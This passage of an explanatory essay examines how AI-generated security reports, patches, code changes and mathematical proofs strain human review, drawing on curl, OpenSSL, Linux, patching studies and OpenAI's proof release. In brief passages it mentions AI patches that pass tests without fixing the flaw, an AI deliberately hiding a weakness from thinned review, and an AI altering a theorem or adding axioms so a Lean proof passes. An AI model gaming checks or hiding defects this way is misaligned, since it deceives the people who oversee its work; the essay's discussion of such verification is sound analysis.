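curl tried simply closing the door. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg later described the month as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers reviewed code changes that had been waiting and worked on parts of curl they had neglected. Customers with support contracts kept their access to the team throughout. The pause could have given other companies a reason to buy a contract, but none did.

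The relief didn't last. Stenberg (2025) counted two reports in one week of October 2025, neither of them a security problem. A year later, about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, and Stenberg wrote in an email of 24 October 2026 that sorting them took most of his week. In response, curl made all reports of low or medium severity public from 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. He didn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share the work.

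Ignoring AI-written reports altogether would have been worse. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with the company's OSS Scanner. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file with curl. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. curl had published only two other vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021. Stenberg and his colleagues have to read a great many reports of trivial flaws, partly because any report might describe a serious one.

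### Why better reports take longer to judge

Stenberg's slides estimate that assessing a report takes "hours to days", and longer for better reports. Stenberg has also written that the assessment usually involves several members of the security team. Once they have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

A maintainer can usually close a fabricated report early, for example after searching for the function it names and finding that it doesn't exist. An accurate report passes such checks, often with a program that reliably triggers the bug, and the maintainer then has to decide whether the bug is a security problem. That depends on what curl's documentation promises, what an attacker can control, and how other software uses the library. AI models often construct sequences of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to use. The maintainer can't reject such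 a report as false and has to work out whether the bug could harm anyone.

Maintainers can confirm a vulnerability by finding one realistic way to exploit it, but to show that a bug is harmless they have to rule out every such way, including those that involve applications they have never seen. A serious flaw with a good demonstration can therefore be quick to confirm, as Tong's was, while a minor one takes much longer to dismiss. Even after this work, the answer can be unclear. In an email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday afternoon, then retracting the decision after concluding that it was just a bug.

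Stenberg also complains that each report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats the same explanation several times. If the flaw is real, the curl team has to write or correct a patch, find out which versions contain the bug, agree on the details with the reporter, and publish an advisory. The team considered dismissing every low-severity report, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and someone else can issue an entry for a real vulnerability that the project has declined to list.

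### curl's verdict on Anthropic's findings

curl had some experience with Anthropic's models before it joined OSS Scanner. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan the code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent a few hours on them and agreed with one, at low severity, as heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) recounts. Three described behavior that the documentation already explained, and the other was an ordinary bug. curl was an unusually hard target by then. Other AI tools had already led to 200–300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

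Tong's discovery in September persuaded curl to sign up for the scanner, whose reports Anthropic sends out without human review or triage. On 5 November, a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 rated low and one medium, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg fed the 45 into GitHub over several days so that they wouldn't all land on the team at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts:

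| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The count that Garrity cited, in which 19 of 34 findings were not vulnerabilities, probably came from an earlier stage of this assessment.

About 41 of the 45 findings (91%) would count as true positives under the looser standard of Anthropic's dashboard, close to the dashboard's own rate of 94.2%. Under curl's standard, 11% were correctly reported as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often presented bugs as vulnerabilities.

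The 11% partly reflects curl's standards at the time, because curl had recently raised its bar for low severity and would probably have accepted more of the findings a year earlier. Finding the ordinary bugs also had some value, and curl had fixed most of them by 18 November, with eleven left. But most were problems no user had ever run into, and Stenberg said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

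The completely wrong finding described curl's correct behavior as a flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who knew why the code was written that way could see the mistake, but a hurried reviewer from outside the project could have approved the change.

### Expert hours per published vulnerability

The encryption library OpenSSL has a similar problem with volume. It received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article by someone at OpenSSL. In twelve months, just over 400 vulnerability reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The writer says a report of a harmless flaw takes about as much expert attention as a report of a real one, and sometimes more.

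Neither OpenSSL nor curl has published an average review time, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose first that a report takes 4 expert hours, and then that it takes 16, or two working days:

reports per published vulnerability = 400 ÷ 43 ≈ 9.3

expert hours at 4 hours per report = 9.3 × 4 ≈ 37

expert hours at 16 hours per report = 9.3 × 16 ≈ 149

The whole year's reports would then take 1,600 or 6,400 hours, roughly the work of one or four full-time people. At 70 reports a month, OpenSSL would need two or nine full-time people. Under the same two assumptions, each confirmed vulnerability would take about 26 or 103 hours at curl's April rate, and 36 or 144 hours at the rate for Anthropic's 45 findings.

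The lower assumption looks closer to the truth for minor flaws. Stenberg's email of 14 November 2026 shows that curl had reached a view on nearly all of the 45 findings within nine days. At 16 hours each, all 45 would have taken 720 hours, or more than 11 hours a day from every member of the security team, including weekends, while other reports were still arriving. Others may have helped, since the findings were public, but the average was probably well under 16 hours. These estimates cover only the time to reach a verdict, and patches and advisories take additional time.

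Even a short check of each finding can cost far more than the AI scan itself. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a software security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast has a commercial interest in making raw AI scans look expensive. But Stenberg estimates that review takes much longer than 30 minutes for curl, so the ratio could be higher for a project like his.

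### Several people, one finding

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a private mailing list for security reports. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, counted two to three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to the blog post that quoted Kroah-Hartman. The rate rose about 12- to 35-fold in roughly two years.

Many of these reports describe the same flaws. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that in May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed enormous duplication by different people using the same tools. On a private list, a reporter can't see that someone else sent the same finding the day before. Each copy is also worded differently and includes several pages of explanation, so a maintainer has to read some of it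 to notice the match.

The cost of duplicates is easy to add to the arithmetic of review:

hours per distinct finding = *h* + (*d* − 1) × *q*

Here *h* is the time a full assessment takes, *d* is the number of times the finding arrives, and *q* is the time it takes to recognize a repeat. Assuming a full assessment takes 4 hours, the finding arrives three times, and each repeat takes half an hour to recognize, reviewers spend 5 hours on the finding instead of 4. If they miss the match and assess every copy in full, they spend 12 hours.

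Repeated reports of a flaw add little reassurance that it is real, because people who run the same model on the same code may well get the same mistake. For the same reason, Bostrom's proposal to compare answers from several oracles would help little here.

Duplicate reports have also led some maintainers to give up on secrecy. Tarreau, quoted in Elektroniktidningen, called embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find. Under the kernel's new rules, bugs found with AI are public by default and go directly to the maintainers responsible, along with a way to reproduce them. Someone about to report a flaw can then check whether it has already been reported. curl's public reports should make similar checks possible.

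But turning away one source of reports might not save much work. Stenberg thought that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for its 45 findings, other people with capable models would probably have found and reported them separately.

### Too few people who know the code

Security engineers are scarce, and these projects specifically lack reviewers who know the project well. Three of the five "confirmed" flaws from the May scan were behavior that curl had documented, which someone familiar with its documentation could recognize quickly. An equally skilled engineer from elsewhere would first have to learn what curl promises its users and why. Knowing curl's transfer code also doesn't help much in judging whether a flaw in OpenSSL's encryption matters, so maintainers can't easily cover for each other across projects.

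Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that curl's security team is hard to expand because most of its work happens in private and requires an unusual set of very advanced skills. He would like companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers' time. That money would help people who already know the code spend more hours on it, but new reviewers would first need time to learn it, probably from the people who are already overloaded.

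Making minor reports public has brought in some help. In an email of 21 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had accepted code from more than 200 people during the year, a record, and that five newcomers had each made at least ten accepted changes. Volunteers now submit fixes for some of the reported bugs, often with the help of AI. New security reports had also slowed to eight that week, and none had been confirmed as a vulnerability. But somebody who knows curl still has to check each fix, and Stenberg was spending more of his time reviewing other people's changes.

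## Reviewing AI-written patches and other code changes

Once maintainers agree that a flaw is real, AI models can write a fix in minutes, but the maintainers then have to review the fix as well. A good security patch closes the flaw at its cause, keeps the program's normal behavior, and adds no new flaw. Passing the project's tests is not enough to show this, because most tests check how the program behaves in ordinary use rather than under attack. *Not Just Any Example* (2026), a study of how projects have repaired security flaws, warns that AI-written patches can pass the tests without solving the security problem.

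### Patches that pass every automatic check

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, measures how often this happens. The team tested ten combinations of AI model and coding agent on 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The crashes came from artificial flaws made for a competition held by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Each agent got the code, an input that caused the crash, and the crash log. A script then applied the agent's patch, compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to three attempts in total.

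The group then reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 patches that had passed every automatic check but were wrong. About 20% of the passing patches were wrong for the best combinations, and about 40% for the worst.

In 55 of the 145, the patch stopped the crash but changed what the program normally does. For example, several agents added a correct check for missing data but made the function return early, so the program skipped the rest of its work. In 38, the patch treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculated length that had made it overflow. In 28, the agent addressed the right defect but made the check too weak. Some patches had more than one of these problems. The reviewers disagreed about four patches.

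If a patch only enlarges the buffer, replaying the crash won't reveal the remaining flaw, because the crash no longer happens. A reviewer has to work out why the old buffer overflowed, which takes much the same understanding of the flaw as writing the fix. This limits how much time a patch saves a maintainer. Stenberg has said that fixing a confirmed flaw in curl is usually quick, so a patch that takes as long to check as to write would save his team no time.

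Manual checking also limited the experiment, because it led the group to run each combination only once. Running each one ten times would have taken little more than computer time, but the researchers would then have had 6,300 patches to read.

Still, the patches are getting better. In 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of the same 63 crashes, and about 62% of its passing patches were correct. The best combinations in early 2026 correctly fixed about 45, and about 80% of their passing patches were correct. Reviewers would have had to check about 1.6 passing patches for each correct one in 2025, and about 1.25 in 2026. They would still have to read every passing patch, because they wouldn't know in advance which ones were wrong.

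### The FLAWED study

1Password, which sells password managers and other security software, got much worse results on harder flaws. In August 2026, it launched a research group, Off-by-1 Labs, with a paper by Keith Hoodlet, Axel Mierczuk and Spencer Michaels, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

The researchers chose six serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the Exim mail server. Each complete fix required changes to several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Josh Bressers in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that all six were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training.

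The company's summary, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), explains the sample. The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability they combined nine prompts with three setups and had each model make 20 attempts at every combination:

patches = 6 vulnerabilities × 2 models × 9 prompts × 3 setups × 20 attempts = 6,480

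They removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The other 6,080 turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, normal behavior kept, no new flaw | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but unrelated behavior changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw still open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

Only the first row counted as success, so 74% of the patches failed. The researchers had expected more than 67% to succeed. If a patch only has to make the program secure, the success rate rises to 46.1%, the sum of the first two rows. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave the success rate as 47%, which probably reflects this looser standard. But a patch that rejects valid input may break the software for its users, and a maintainer would have good reason to refuse it.

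More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were still fragile, because the model had blocked one route to the dangerous code and left that code in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, passed users' input to a component that could execute commands hidden in it. The right fix was to swap the component for a restricted one, but both models often disabled certain characters in the input instead. Such a patch stops the attack in the bug report, though an attacker may find another that avoids those characters.

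When the prompts contained only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompts gave the wrong cause or pointed toward the wrong fix. Real bug reports contain such errors too. A model asked to act on the harmful recommendation among Anthropic's curl findings might well have followed it.

1Password benefits commercially from attention to security risks and used the study to launch a research group, so a striking result would be more useful to it. But it has released all 6,480 patches and its testing software, so others can check the work. A bigger limitation is that the study covered only six vulnerabilities, even though the models wrote many patches for each, and success rates varied considerably among the six. The researchers also picked flaws that needed complex fixes. CyberScoop pointed out that they hadn't tested newer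 models such as Mythos. According to 1Password, people who responded to the paper suggested that its default tool settings and cost limits might have held the models back.

In a harsher criticism, the security blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) claims that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If that's true, the 26% is unreliable, but missed defects would make the patches look better than they are. So this criticism, unlike the one about settings, gives no reason to think the models did well.

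The 26% is compatible with Team Atlanta's much higher figures because Team Atlanta's agents had a crash to replay and could correct failed attempts, and the 60–80% covers only patches that had already passed the tests. Results should be closer to Team Atlanta's when maintainers have good tests and a reliable demonstration of the flaw, and closer to 1Password's when the flaw is complicated and the report is doubtful.

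An attempt in the FLAWED study cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At a 26% success rate, that is roughly $8 to $11 of AI work per clean patch. If a reviewer needs two hours for each patch, an assumption, and has to look at all of them:

expert hours per clean patch = 2 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 7.7

At an assumed $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost $770, or about 70 to 95 times as much as the AI's work. Automatic tests would lower the cost of the expert's time by rejecting some of the bad patches first. But a tenfold cut in the price of generating patches would save less than $10 per clean patch.

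### How fast people can read code

Software engineers measured review speed long before AI wrote much code. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from a training course in which developers review their own work. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective, catching more than half of the defects in the code. In a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment company Cisco, the code-review software vendor SmartBear supported a faster limit of roughly 300 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because they find fewer defects as they tire.

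The number of changed lines that one person can inspect in a week is therefore:

lines per week = lines per hour × review hours per week

| Review time per week (assumed) | At 200 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, alongside other work | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 hours, about half of a working week | 4,000 | 8,000 |

These figures probably overstate how well people would review AI-written code. The developers Kemerer and Paulk studied already knew what their programs were for, while a reviewer of somebody else's program has to learn that first. Even with this advantage, the developers missed a large share of the defects at the recommended pace.

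Line counts are also a poor guide to how long a security patch takes to review. At 200 lines an hour, a five-line patch takes a minute and a half to read, but its main fault may be that it leaves the same flaw unfixed elsewhere. The reviewer can find that only by searching code outside the patch. Lines-per-hour rates suit ordinary development better, where reviewers mostly read new features and routine fixes.

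### A company that doubled its output

Few companies let outsiders see what happens when AI greatly increases the amount of code waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on an anonymous, mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that an engineer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main program.

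The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the end of this period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends. Output rose by about 12% when someone began using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate, which removes company-wide effects in each month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

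The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

He and his colleagues regard the effects as an upper bound because conditions were unusually favorable. The company set no limits on spending for AI tools, encouraged experiments, and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories from before 2022, the estimated increase in output from starting to use AI was about 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most companies should expect a smaller increase in code, but they won't necessarily have less trouble with review, since they might also have fewer people able to read it.

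Reviewers faced more work for two reasons. First, the company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Second, each pull request was longer. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, carefully reading one developer's monthly changes would have taken 26 hours at first and 63 hours later. If developers shared this reading equally, each would have spent about 15 hours a week on it, up from six.

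That estimate is high for the typical change. The median pull request, at 61 lines, would take about 18 minutes to review. Large changes raise the average, and they may contain generated files that nobody needs to study closely. But even if the estimate were much lower, review time would still have to grow about 2.4 times, in proportion to the number of lines.

The company handled the load mainly by giving people less of the code to review:

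| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems, so the researchers can't tell how many approvals were given without careful review. But it would be surprising if reviewers had found time to read the additional changes just as carefully and had nothing more to say.

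The percentages can be combined with the growth in volume. If they apply to the same starting period:

growth in commented reviews = 3.1 × 21% ÷ 39% ≈ 1.7 times

growth per reviewer = 1.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.1 times

growth in pull requests that no person reviewed = 3.1 × 32% ÷ 11% ≈ 9 times

So the total amount of detailed human review at the company grew, mostly because there were more reviewers. The amount each person did hardly changed. Nearly all the rest of the growth in code changes was in changes that were approved quickly or that no person reviewed.

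AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, and received about 9% more human comments, than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging or closing in 2026, at the end of the study, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall times fell after a peak in 2025 because more changes skipped this kind of review.

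He and colleagues found no sudden drop in the quality of the code the company let through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew 1.4 times per developer, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

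This is evidence that a company can cut human review without immediate trouble. Perhaps much of the earlier review found little that mattered. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A weakness that an AI system hid on purpose could remain in the program for years without affecting the revert rate.

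Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which is autonomous use. The company's original measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, showed the speed-up but not the change in who was reading the code.

Some companies may keep a human approval step that does little, which would make their use of AI question-answer use in name only. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, told CyberScoop that it was premature to let AI agents merge security patches freely. But he expected automatic checks to become necessary as AI produces more code, and thought that 90% of the time the human part might just be "did the cross check look good?"

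### Review in public repositories

Data on public code are broader but less detailed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories that at least 100 users had starred. They found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI agents.

These numbers suggest that people wave AI-written code through, but the comparison with human authors complicates matters. Duma and colleagues also looked at repositories that had both kinds of pull request:

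| | AI-written, all repositories | AI-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviews, among those reviewed | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Some human review, among all (arithmetic) | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, AI-written changes were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human-written ones, and people took part in the reviews about equally often. Much of the 61% therefore seems to reflect which projects use AI agents. Many of these projects may be run by one person who has nobody else to ask for a review.

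About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes in these repositories were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone giving these instructions may have read the code closely, or may only have passed error messages back and forth with the agent until the errors disappeared. The remaining comments include detailed criticism and one-word thanks, so counting them doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

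Duma and colleagues caution against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight. GitHub records only what people do on its site, so a developer who asks an agent for a change, reads it carefully in an editor and then merges it may leave no recorded review. The 61% is best understood as the share without a recorded review, and the share that nobody read must be lower.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked how many merged pull requests had no human review. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written ones had none. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%. This is strong evidence that review doesn't inevitably decline as AI writes more code. However, projects that review more may merge fewer changes, and the figures don't measure how carefully people read.

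Whether AI-written changes look better or worse reviewed than human-written ones depends on whether the person who requested a change counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had asked the agent for it. The figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether to count the requester should depend on the purpose. Requesters know what the change was supposed to do, which helps them judge whether it solves the right problem. But they may share the agent's mistaken assumptions, especially if those came from their own instructions.

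AI-written code seems to take somewhat more of people's time when they do engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found more comments on AI-written code but no more rounds. Neither result suggests that the typical AI-written change takes twice as long to review, so the pressure on reviewers comes mainly from the number and size of the changes.

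Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners with experience of code review. Most of the reported concerns are about missing context. Reviewers wanted to know why the author had made the change, how they had tested it, and who would maintain it. Someone who wrote the code by hand usually knows at least why they wrote it, but someone submitting AI-written code may not be able to answer any of these questions, and the reviewer then has to work out the answers or reject the change.

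AI reviews don't obviously replace this human work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI agents had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. Projects may leave their least promising changes to the AI, though, which could explain some of the gap.

### More code, but few more releases

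If review limits software releases, AI should increase the amount of code people write more than the amount of software they release. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%.

The ceiling formula from the first section gives a sense of what this could mean. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, the rest of the work stayed the same, and the whole process became 1.3 times as fast. Then the share of the original work that AI did not speed up would be:

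*r* = (1 ÷ 1.3 − 1 ÷ 2.8) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 64%

Review is only part of that 64%. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it with users, coordinating with other teams and waiting for a planned release date. The calculation also treats the largest increase in activity as if it applied to everyone, which makes the estimate too high. And teams may have put more changes into each release, in which case counting releases understates how much software reached users. A shortage of review would produce this gap, but these other causes could too.

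Timing each stage of the work gives better evidence about the cause. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took slightly less time than comparable ones to go from first commit to submission. They then waited about 15% longer for the first human review and took about 20% longer from there to a decision. The added delay therefore came after submission, when the author needed someone else's attention. But this doesn't show that releases slowed down, because the company avoided much of the delay by merging more changes without human review.

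## Checking AI-written mathematical proofs

Proofs should be the easiest AI output to review. Bostrom used them as his example of answers that are easy to verify, and a computer can do much of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written proofs at once, but a computer had checked fewer than half of the main results.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on GitHub. They addressed 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI grouped them into the same number of families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems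 and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Translating a proof into such a language is called formalizing it. If each family has one main result, about 156 were formalized and 216 still depended on human readers. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative gives a slightly different figure, saying the company published about half of the results without full verification.

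OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalized results could contain errors. It withdrew three the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but the share with errors is probably higher, since a day is very little time to check that many.

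Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. A proof assistant would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. The error also shows why the order of review matters, since an expert who first checks a result that several manuscripts rely on may save colleagues from reading the others needlessly.

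Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority, which don't have Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the texts he looked at cited other people's work better. Siobhan Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told her one proof would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

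These are mostly first impressions. By late November, nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outside mathematicians had confirmed. An independent advisory group helped OpenAI plan the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group explicitly said it had not validated the results.

Finding the right manuscripts to read takes time too. The list of summaries alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on number theory and Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. That is far below the overall rate of 42%, which suggests formalization was uneven across fields.

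Earlier results show why mathematicians worry about the unformalized proofs. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a test with ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with a newer internal model. After consulting experts, it thought at least five answers were probably correct, then raised this to six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". The October model is presumably much better, but readers of its proofs face the same difficulty.

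### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof in these steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in the formal language, using definitions from a shared library or new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, usually as a list of commands such as "split this into two cases" or "apply that earlier theorem".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, with every small step written out.
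4. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. A step may use only definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) and theorems that the kernel has already accepted.
5. If every step passes, the kernel accepts the theorem. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

The AI can use any commands in the second step, however strange, because a bad command only produces a proof that the kernel rejects. The reader therefore has to trust the kernel, which is the same for every theorem, but can ignore how clever or dishonest the author was. A longer proof takes more computer time to check but no more of the reader's time.

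An incomplete Lean proof can compile. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step so they can work on the rest first. Quartz (2026) took the absence of "sorry" in an earlier OpenAI release to mean that the computer had verified every step. Checking for "sorry" is necessary, but an author could also declare the missing step an axiom, so the reader should also have Lean list every axiom the proof uses.

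An AI could also change the theorem to make it easier to prove. In *Updates*, a developer writing as gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using tools to confirm that the finished proof proves exactly those statements. All of these checks are automatic, but none can show whether the original statement was the right one.

### What people still have to read

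Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and asks for it in the form "for every number *n*, there is a prime larger than *n*". Here is a correct version in Lean, followed by one with a single wrong symbol:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The first line reads "for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *p* such that *p* is larger than *n* and *p* is prime". The second replaces the "and" with an arrow meaning "if ... then", so *p* has to be prime only if it is larger than *n*. Choosing *p* = 0 always works, because 0 is never larger than *n*. The kernel will rightly accept this one-line proof, which contains nothing about primes.

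Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a paper can therefore mean something different in Lean, even though every symbol looks right.

Experts make subtler versions of these mistakes. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, dropped a version of Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic about how many different countable structures can satisfy a set of axioms. Roughly, the conjecture is that this number is never strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, implies that no such sizes exist, so anyone who assumes it can prove this version immediately without learning anything about the structures. The team also used AI agents to write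 and review its Lean statements, so AI did part of the one check that a proof assistant leaves to people.

### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

OpenAI's best-known proof depends on this sort of detail. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says it proved that breakdown can happen, in the two forms that Clay labels C and D.

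In these forms, an external force may push the fluid, but the force has to be smooth. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because one could pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite and define the force as whatever makes the equations balance. OpenAI says its proof meets the condition because the huge terms in the equations cancel and leave a smooth force. Someone checking the Lean version therefore has to confirm that the formal statement requires the force to be smooth. A specialist can do this without reading the construction of the flow, which contains nearly all the difficulty.

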